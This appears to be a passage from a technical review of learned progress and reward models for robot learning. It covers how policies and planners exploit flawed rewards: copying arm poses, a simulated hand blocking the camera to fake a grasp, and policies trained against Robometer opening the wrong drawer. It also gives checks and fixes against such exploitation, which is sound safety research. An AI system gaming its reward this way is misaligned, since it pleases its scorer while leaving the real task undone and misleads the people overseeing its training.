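| Practice, fine-tuned Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Practice, SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

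With recorded data, using SARM2's scores as weights for imitation worked about as well as using them as rewards for reinforcement learning. Practice then improved the results further, but only when the reward varied during the task. A single success signal after several minutes of folding did not help. SARM2 beat Robometer in all three columns, though with 12 or 20 trials each, part of the lead could be luck.

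Practice still required people to label about 100 of the robot's early attempts, so that SARM2 could adapt to them, and to reset the scene between attempts. Chen and colleagues describe π\*0.6, which also learns from the robot's own attempts, as more demanding to train because it relies on skilled operators to step in and correct it.

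## How do agents exploit a badly shaped distance?

Every learned distance scores some scenes wrongly, and the harm depends on whether an agent searches for those scenes. Suppose a network classifies images by whether the block has reached its goal, and labels one failure in a hundred as a success. It looks excellent on recorded attempts. Then a planner tries 300 action sequences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the goal. On average, 0.3 of them succeed, and about 3 fail but are labeled as successes. The planner picks the sequence with the best score, so its choice is about ten times as likely to be a false success as a real one.

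A planner or learning algorithm exploits a distance when it produces a wrongly scored scene because of that score. If the scene came about for another reason, the wrong score is an ordinary prediction error. Accuracy on recorded data weights each scene by how often it occurs in the recordings, but training a policy changes how often it occurs. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that an accurate progress estimator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

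*RoboReward* (2026) describes scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model for robotics. The model gave only 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open. It gave full marks for moving a toy monkey onto a towel when the gripper was only holding the monkey above the towel. If these scores were used as rewards in training, the low one would weaken the signal for a correct action, and the high one could teach the robot to stop with the toy in the air.

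### Matching the arm and leaving the object

When the arm's pose accounts for most of a distance, a planner can make it small by copying that pose. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) shows this with pixel distance and distance in a spatial autoencoder's features. With either one, the planner moved the arm toward its position in an example of success and neglected the task. A planner using a learned measure of success completed the task. On that successful trajectory, the pixel and autoencoder distances fell much less, even though each frame was closer to success.

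*DOCK* showed that the object can contribute very little to an embedding distance. From each of 360 simulated states, it ran 300 action sequences and compared the resulting images with the goal, using features from the pretrained encoder DINOv3. The background contributed 64% of the distance, the robot 33% and the object 3%. The object accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in distance between sequences. The rank correlation between this distance and a measure of real progress was 0.03. The simulator produced the images, so prediction errors could not explain these results.

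### Hiding the evidence

The best-known case of hiding comes from a 2017 OpenAI post on learning from human preferences. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward came from people's judgements of video clips, but a distance to a goal image can be fooled in the same way. In a related case, Hu and colleagues' planner moved the arm out of the picture to lower its pixel error.

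Current reward models offer little protection against such exploitation. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of them on videos of real robots. Most of the models that compared pairs of images reported progress even when the camera showed nothing of the task. None had a way to indicate that the evidence was insufficient. The five models with separate inputs for each view judged progress better from a poor main view plus two other cameras than from a good view alone.

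### Stopping where every small move looks worse

When Chen and colleagues tested pixel differences, the arm went straight to its final position without fetching the object. It then got stuck, because going back for the object would have increased the pixel difference. The dot in You and colleagues' two-room task got stuck in a similar way.

An agent stuck in a false minimum isn't exploiting the distance in the strict sense, because its score is mediocre rather than undeservedly good. A planner that looks further ahead may escape the false minimum, but a more thorough search makes exploitation worse. That may be why several encoders had lower success rates when Ma and colleagues used a larger search. Hovering and moving back and forth for reward are separate problems, because the reward formula can cause them even when the distance is exact.

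### Reaching scenes unlike the training data

The training data for a classifier that separates images of success from images of random movement may include no images of a block on the floor. Its training then doesn't determine how it scores such a scene, and a policy that tries many actions may accidentally reach a scene like this that gets a high score.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) tested this kind of classifier in three simulated tasks. The classifier learned to distinguish examples of success from states that a random policy had visited, and its output served as the reward. The agent did well in a maze but failed at a pushing task and a task with a four-legged robot. It did much better on both when the training data also included states from the current policy, labelled as failures. This fits the explanation that the trained policies had reached states where the first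 classifier was unreliable, although the success rates alone don't prove it.

### Producing a look-alike of success

In a test from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a big pot put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. Competing reward models scored this 4 or 5 out of 5, when the correct score was 1. Liang, Lin and colleagues found a related weakness in general-purpose vision-language models, which detected dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones because a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress.

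These are prediction errors, since nobody trained a policy on the scores. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy is trained on such scores.

### A policy that learned both drawers

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The simulator measured both drawers' positions, but the reward model received only camera images.

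Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained by imitation and fine-tuned it against Robometer, the reward model trained on progress labels and comparisons of videos. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimate of the probability of success in the last frame. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Control runs used the middle drawer's true opening as the reward instead. The table shows the outcomes over 512 simulated starting conditions and in 120 trials on a real robot arm.

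| Reward in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

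In simulation, training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. All five training runs showed both increases, as did three repetitions. Training on the true opening raised success at least as much but hardly changed wrong-object failures, so the task and the learning algorithm did not cause that increase. Training against RoboReward-8B, a separate reward model, produced the same pattern in all three runs.

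The policies ran on the real robot without further training. Those trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as the initial policy. They differed from the policies trained on the true opening by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect on hardware is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

Someone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training was working.

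### Why both outcomes grew

Robometer's average score on the initial policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts were other failures that achieved little, and their average score works out to about 0.18.

Many learning algorithms limit how far the new policy may stray from the old one. If the limit takes the form of a penalty, the ideal new policy makes each attempt τ with the probability

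P′(τ) ∝ P(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where P is the old probability, r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't need to score higher than success.

In a simplified example where every attempt gets the average score for its outcome and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. If wrong-object failures scored 0.18, like the other failures, successes would rise to 34% and wrong-object failures would fall to 11%.

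The attempts themselves show the same shift. Luo and colleagues repeated the study with a second drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. After five training runs against Robometer, they compared new and old attempts from the same starting conditions. Of the old failures that were not wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

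Stronger optimization can lower the success rate. In a simpler setup, the policy stayed fixed and the algorithm only learned which of 24 noise patterns to feed it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, because the highest-scoring attempts were ones with the wrong object.

Robometer's overall accuracy concealed all this. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 53.9%, close to guessing, and against other failures it was 91.4%. Since 83% of the failures were of the easy sort, the overall figure is

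0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85%

Robometer recognized the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. Its scores dropped almost to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup, but when the instruction named the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

### A check before training

Researchers can use the same rule to predict the problem before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt and score it with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the attempts from video.

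A stacking task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a block and ignore a nearly identical decoy. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the right cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble when the decoy was in the second position, and none when the cubes swapped places. During training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in the second position and fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. Their predictions held in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

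The check only catches a wrong outcome if somebody has thought to label it and the initial policy produces it often enough to measure. It would miss an exploit that appears only after the policy has changed.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames, in which an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing.

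With this reward, wrong-object failures scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on it produced about the same results as training on the true drawer opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

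A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. The initial policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, though the resulting policies worked on the real robot. It also removes penalties along with rewards. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the vase standing. Reward models can overlook such damage even without re-rendering. *Position* (2026), a paper on training reward models with examples of bad behaviour, describes a robot that moves an object as asked but topples a bowl on the way.

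### Retraining on the agent's own states

Hartikainen and colleagues refit the distance to step counts from recent attempts. This trains it on the scenes that the policy reaches, but it provides no step-count label for dead ends.

Another approach gives high scores to states near the goal in demonstrations and pushes the scores of the agent's own states toward zero. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that if the robot finds a shorter route than the demonstrator took, the states along that route also get low scores, which discourages the robot from using it.

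*Generalize and Guide* (2026) replaces the flat penalty with one that grows with the number of steps to the nearest demonstrated state. It fixes the distance at zero for demonstrated states and raises it everywhere else, but penalizes any state whose distance exceeds that of the next state by more than a constant ζ. A state ten steps away therefore gets a distance of about 10ζ. The agent can follow the decreasing distance back from unfamiliar scenes, but this takes it to the demonstrated states rather than directly to the goal, so the distance still discourages shortcuts.

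### VICE's negatives

The method from *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, called VICE, alternates between training a classifier and training the policy. The positives are examples of success, and the negatives are single states that the current policy visits, not pairs of images as in LEXA. If the two classes are equally large, the ideal classifier gives a state s the score

C(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p_π(s))

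where p₊ is how often s occurs among the examples and p_π is how often the policy visits it. A false success that never occurs in the examples should drop to zero after the policy starts visiting it. The same applies if the policy matches only the arm. The classifier then receives negatives with the right arm pose and the block in the wrong place, so it has to use the block.

The classifier also trains on the policy's real successes as negatives. When the policy visits successful states as often as they occur in the examples, the classifier scores them 0.5. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains that the opposite problem arises early in training, when the classifier may soon score almost everything the policy does near zero, because telling the policy's states from successes is easier than reaching success. With the reward −ln(1 − C), scores of 0.001 and 0.0001 earn rewards of about 0.001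 and 0.0001, which give the policy almost no guidance. The classifier therefore needs regularization to keep it from becoming too certain.

The original algorithm also needed fresh data from the current policy and examples of success that included actions. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) removed both requirements and had a person answer questions during training. Negative examples still can't help the classifier separate two scenes that look the same to it, so hidden objects and close look-alikes remain a problem.

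### Masking the robot

Masking the arm directly counters the copying of its pose, and it produced the large gains in Hu and colleagues' pushing tests. *DOCK* shows its limits. With all of DINOv3's features, a planner placed the object in 3 of 21 tasks when the arm was visible, and removing the arm from the images raised that to 8. Even then, the rank correlation between feature distance and the object's true distance from its goal was only 0.05, with the background still present and the object still filling few pixels.

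Masking also leaves false minima in place. It would do little about the wrong drawer, because the misleading part of the image there is another piece of furniture, not the robot.

### Pessimism over an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Their estimates tend to be close together for familiar scenes and far apart for unfamiliar ones, so adding the standard deviation of the estimates to their average can give a more cautious distance. If five networks estimate 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 steps, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the cautious distance is 10.6. If they estimate 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 7.1, so the cautious distance is 17.1.

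*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a related method that trains several imitation policies on expert data. The agent gets a reward of 1 where the policies largely agree about the expert's action and −1 where they don't. This is evidence that disagreement can serve as a reward, but it doesn't test a visual distance.

Pessimism should help most with unfamiliar scenes, but it can't help when all the networks make the same mistake. *CRITICHACK* suggests that this happens. RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, and Robometer gave them nearly the same score, 0.64 and 0.61. Combining the two would have revealed little disagreement about the wrong drawer.

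### Gentler training and a separate success check

Stopping training early doesn't prevent the problem either. In the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose over those rounds, so stopping earlier meant fewer wrong-object failures but also fewer successes.

A separate success check helped. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled, including some by policies trained against learned rewards. In the second layout, they compared the classifier with Robometer and with the product of their scores.

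| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Success classifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Product of both | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |

Adding Robometer to the classifier brought no measurable benefit. The check still has to be independent of Robometer, because Robometer's own test for ending an attempt accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes in the simpler setup.

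The classifier's advantage required labels for one particular task. The classifier also used the policy's two cameras, while Robometer used a third, so a better view may explain some of the advantage. It could still mistake a failure for a success if its labels didn't cover that failure or neither camera showed it.

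## Which measurements show that a distance tracks real progress?

Experimenters judge a distance by the agent's learned reward, by how far the object ends up from its goal, or by the success rate. They also check how well the distance correlates with the true path length in a simulator, or how well its scores follow the order of frames in a video. These measurements often give conflicting results.

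### Rewards, centimetres and path lengths

A rising learned reward is weak evidence of progress, because training raises the reward even when the distance is a poor measure of progress. In the example of the arm and the block, the pixel error is 308 when both are out of place. A policy that matches the arm's goal pose but never touches the block reduces the error to 8, which brings the reward 97% of the way to its maximum. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the predicted reward can rise while actual performance falls.

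The object's final position, which Nair and colleagues measured by hand for the puck, is much better evidence because the learned distance isn't used to measure it. But the mean error doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. A mean of 5 cm could come from a robot that always leaves the object 5 cm short, or from one that succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves it 10 cm away. A success rate distinguishes these cases but depends on the tolerance, so it helps to report both the success rate and the mean error.

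In a simulator, researchers can compute the length of the shortest route to the goal from each position and correlate it with the distance being tested. The correlation depends on which positions they include. In You and colleagues' two-room task, it was strong close to the goal but slightly negative over the whole map. Bai and Xiong's Push-T results showed that a high correlation doesn't guarantee good planning. Nobody can compute the shortest route for tasks with a real towel or drawer, so researchers often use the order of frames in a recording instead.

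### Value-order correlation

The usual measure of agreement with frame order comes from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), which introduced Generative Value Learning. In this method, a vision-language model receives the frames of a video in shuffled order and estimates how complete the task is in each. Using the original order worked poorly because successive frames are strongly correlated in time. Shuffling makes the model estimate progress from the images themselves.

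Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the scores and the frames' true order. For n frames with no tied scores,

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's rank by score and its position in the video. The result runs from −1 for scores in reverse order to 1 for scores in the correct order. A distance to a goal image can take the same test, with minus the distance as the score.

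Suppose a model scores five frames of a successful video 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so the second and third frames are each one place off. The squared differences add up to 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

VOC depends only on the ranks of the scores, so scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.99 have a VOC of 1. Some researchers use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with time instead, which is 0.73 for those scores, so VOC figures from different papers are not always comparable.

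A model that ignores the images and outputs the fraction of time elapsed would score the five frames 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Its VOC is a perfect 1. Now suppose the robot drops the block and tries again:

| Frame | Scene | Correct score | Rank | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block on the near side of the wall | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Block held above the wall | 0.50 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Block dropped, farther back than at the start | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 |
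| 4 | Block held just past the wall | 0.55 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Block at its goal | 1.00 | 5 | 1.0 |

The squared differences for the correct scores are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, so their VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Elapsed time still has a VOC of 1. On a video like this, a perfect VOC suggests that the model failed to detect the drop.

For this reason, researchers normally compute VOC on clean, successful videos. A low VOC on these videos is a bad sign, because the scores fail to rise even when the task goes well. A high VOC is much weaker evidence that the scores track progress. Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames to hide their positions from the model, but many later progress models receive frames in order and could raise their VOC by relying on position.

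### Telling success from failure

Elapsed time fails when the test includes failed attempts. The simplest such test pairs each successful attempt at a task with each failed one and counts how often the success gets the higher final score. Elapsed time gives every attempt the same final score, so it never scores the success higher. *Position* uses a finer test that also covers partial successes. It adds up the predicted rewards over each attempt and checks whether the totals rank the attempts in the same order as human scores from 0 to 100.

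Reporting a separate figure for each kind of failure is safer than reporting only an average over all failures, because the average can obscure the failure that matters, as Robometer's did in *CRITICHACK*.

Final scores also don't show whether the reward was right along the way. Liu and colleagues test this by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The test measures the rank correlation between the scores and this expected order in each half, then averages the two. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which averages to zero. A reversed video may show things that cannot happen, such as a block jumping from the table into the gripper, so recordings of real mistakes are still needed.

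### The drop before a retry

Qin and colleagues used such recordings to test ReTVL, their model trained on marked retries. They measured how often a model scored the scene before a mistake higher than the scene where the correction began, and how often it scored the scene after the correction higher than that same scene. A score based only on elapsed time would always fail the first check and pass the second.

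| Model | VOC on clean videos | Success or failure detected | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 84.4% | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 96.4% | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| Value function of π\*0.6 (Qin and colleagues' version) | 0.985 | 100% | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 100% | 74.0% | 96.7% |

TOPReward scores a video by how likely a vision-language model is to answer that the task is complete. Robometer had the best VOC and good success detection, but the worst result before retries. Unlike Robometer and TOPReward, ReTVL had the advantage of training on the same four tasks with marked retries. The version that Qin and colleagues trained on progress labels lowered by hand had a higher VOC than ReTVL and equally perfect success detection, but it did much worse before retries, so choosing by VOC would have meant picking the wrong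 version.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, provide data for a more detailed test. They recorded 3,156 robot episodes and labelled the frames that show mistakes, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. They use these labels to build a target progress curve that falls during each mistake, at most as fast as it was rising before. If progress was rising by 0.01 per frame and had reached 0.4, a 20-frame mistake lowers the target to 0.2. The depth of the fall is a convention, since an empty grasp and a serious drop that last equally long can lower the target by the same amount. It is therefore safer to test whether a model's scores rise and fall with the target than to test their exact size. All the episodes end in success, so they can't be used to test whether a model recognizes a lasting failure.

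### Three outcomes from one mistake

RoboValue, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, has 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 20 of them performed on real robots. People controlled the robots, sometimes completing the tasks and sometimes failing on purpose.

Some recordings come in groups of three that share the same initial mistake. The robot then carries on without correcting it in one, corrects it in another, and tries but fails to correct it in the third. Scores should fall during the mistake in all three, and should not rise afterwards if the robot carries on. They should rise during an attempted correction, then keep rising if it worked and fall if it didn't. A model passes a recording only if its scores move in the right direction at every stage. If each direction were a coin toss, a model would pass a quarter of the recordings without an attempted correction and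 an eighth of the others, or 17% on average.

In other recordings, the robot returns to a scene that looks like an earlier one, although it has completed more of the task. For example, the gripper may return to the same empty position after putting away each of three objects. The test measures VOC on these recordings. Elapsed time alone scores well on it, so the result is informative only alongside the backwards test.

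The last group shows the same task done in different valid orders. If G is the typical gain in score for completing a subtask and D is how much that gain varies between orders, the measure is

consistency = (G − D) / (G + D)

If placing a cup adds 0.2 in one order and 0.4 in another, G is 0.3 and D is 0.1, so the consistency is 0.5. In a tea-set task, one version of Robo-Dopamine, a model that scores progress between two frames, scored placing the cup much higher when it came last than when it came first. Its consistency was −0.41.

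The next table shows results from November 2026 for models that received no demonstration of the test tasks. All figures are multiplied by 100. Flora is trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps, and RynnValue predicts the time left until completion.

| Model | Success above failure | VOC | Forwards and backwards | Recurring scenes | Mistake and recovery | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
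| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 | 67.4 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 | 28.2 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 55.6 | 23.3 | 32.7 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 32.4 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 | 37.6 |

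TOPReward's scores behave much like elapsed time. They have a high VOC and do well on recurring scenes, but they tend to keep rising when the video runs backwards. Robometer detects the reversal but does poorly when scenes recur. GPT-6.1 Sol does well on both tests, and its prompt included explicit instructions to keep credit for completed steps and remove it if they were undone.

All the models do badly on mistakes and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores rose after 89% of successful corrections but fell after only 48% of failed ones. The robot has just handled the object in both successful and failed corrections, and the models tend to score that as progress. Flora identified the timing of mistakes best, but its largest fall in score still began, on average, a quarter of the recording's length away from the real mistake.

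RoboValue also compares the correct instruction with an altered one for the same video. When only the object in the instruction changed, Robometer scored the correct instruction higher in 54% of cases, about what guessing would achieve. It had similar trouble with the two drawers, which were tested on different data.

### Failures that nobody staged

Failures that people act out may be easier to recognize than real ones, so Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies and labelled which parts of the task were complete at each moment. They compared the direction of each model's scores with these labels, one second at a time, and computed VOC on the successful attempts.

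| Model | VOC (Pearson) | Real setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0% | none reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora | 0.915 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 51% | 15% |

About one change in ten was a setback, so a model that reported setbacks at random would be right about 10% of the time. RynnValue detected the most setbacks in this table, but it was right only 15% of the time when it reported one, which is only slightly better than chance. The general-purpose models, which received the whole video here, were much more reliable when they reported a setback but missed three quarters of the setbacks. In one recording, the robot knocked over the shelf it was supposed to put books on. Of the nine models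 whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five lost the gains they had shown before the shelf fell, and two finished with higher scores than before it fell.

The same models were better at scoring finished attempts. The attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora gave the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of tasks, compared with less than half for a random choice. RoboReward almost never detected a setback, but the tenth of attempts it scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes. Final scores may therefore be good enough for filtering recordings even when the scores during an attempt would make a poor reward.

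### Do better scores lead to better policies?

The choice of reward can greatly affect how often a policy succeeds. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same 150 real-robot demonstrations with four reward models and trained a policy on each set of scores with the same algorithm. The policies' success rates ranged from 16.7% to 83.3% over three tasks with ten trials each. Predicting such results requires an offline score that correlates with policy success.

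*RoboReward* reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of policies trained on its rewards. It measures accuracy by the average error against the correct scores, not by agreement with frame order. *Grana* (2026) compared four reward sources and found that those with lower progress errors on 50 held-out tasks led to higher or equal success on both tasks used for training policies. Four sources would fall into the right order on one task by chance about once in 24 times, or more often if ties count. The individual gaps were also small. On one task, the best source led to 13 successes in 20 trials and its strongest competitor led to 10.

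VOC has been a less reliable guide to policy success. *RynnValue* (2026) reports that policies trained on recorded data with its model succeeded 82.5% of the time on four real tasks, compared with 63.8% for Robometer and 23.8% for plain imitation. Yet in RoboValue's tests, both sizes of RynnValue had a lower VOC and a lower overall score than Robometer. They were better at recognizing altered instructions, which may have mattered more. Qin and colleagues' two value functions had almost the same VOC, but ReTVL, which did better before retries, also led to clearly better policies.

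These comparisons involve only a few models, often tested by the people who built one of them. They support using accuracy on labelled attempts, including failures, to decide which rewards to try first, but they don't give a threshold above which a reward is safe to train on. None shows that VOC alone predicts policy success. The pre-training check in *CRITICHACK* is more specific because it scores outcomes that a particular policy already produces.

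### A minimal protocol for a robot experiment

Four checks would cover the main risks of using distance to a goal image as the reward for training a robot arm to move a block past a wall.

1. **Measure the outcome by hand.** Before training, the team should define success, for example as the block lying within 3 cm of its goal. After each trial, someone who doesn't know which reward trained the policy measures the block's position. The team then reports the errors in centimetres as well as the success rate. Twenty trials are few: 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

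2. **Hold out failures.** The team should set aside recordings of successes, of the arm reaching its pictured pose without the block, of drops followed by retries, and of the arm moving the wrong object. None of them may be used to train the distance. For each kind of failure, the team counts how often a success scores higher, and for the drops, how often the score falls and then recovers. Elapsed time should go through the same tests as a baseline.

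3. **Move the camera.** A second camera, slightly shifted and turned, should film the same attempts. The team scores this footage once with the original goal image and once with a goal image from the new position. If only the original image causes errors, taking a new photograph solves the problem. If both do, the distance depends on the viewpoint. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that changing the main camera altered the predicted direction of progress more often than running a model twice on the same input.

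4. **Test again after optimisation.** The team trains several policies with the new reward and several with a reward for success alone, keeping everything else the same. It then measures the block's final position again and repeats the tests from step 2 on the trained policies' own failures. If the learned reward has risen but the block ends no closer to its goal, the policies have found a fault in the distance. For a planner, the equivalent test is to give it more action sequences to search. If the predicted cost keeps falling while success falls too, the larger search is finding scenes that the distance wrongly rates as close.
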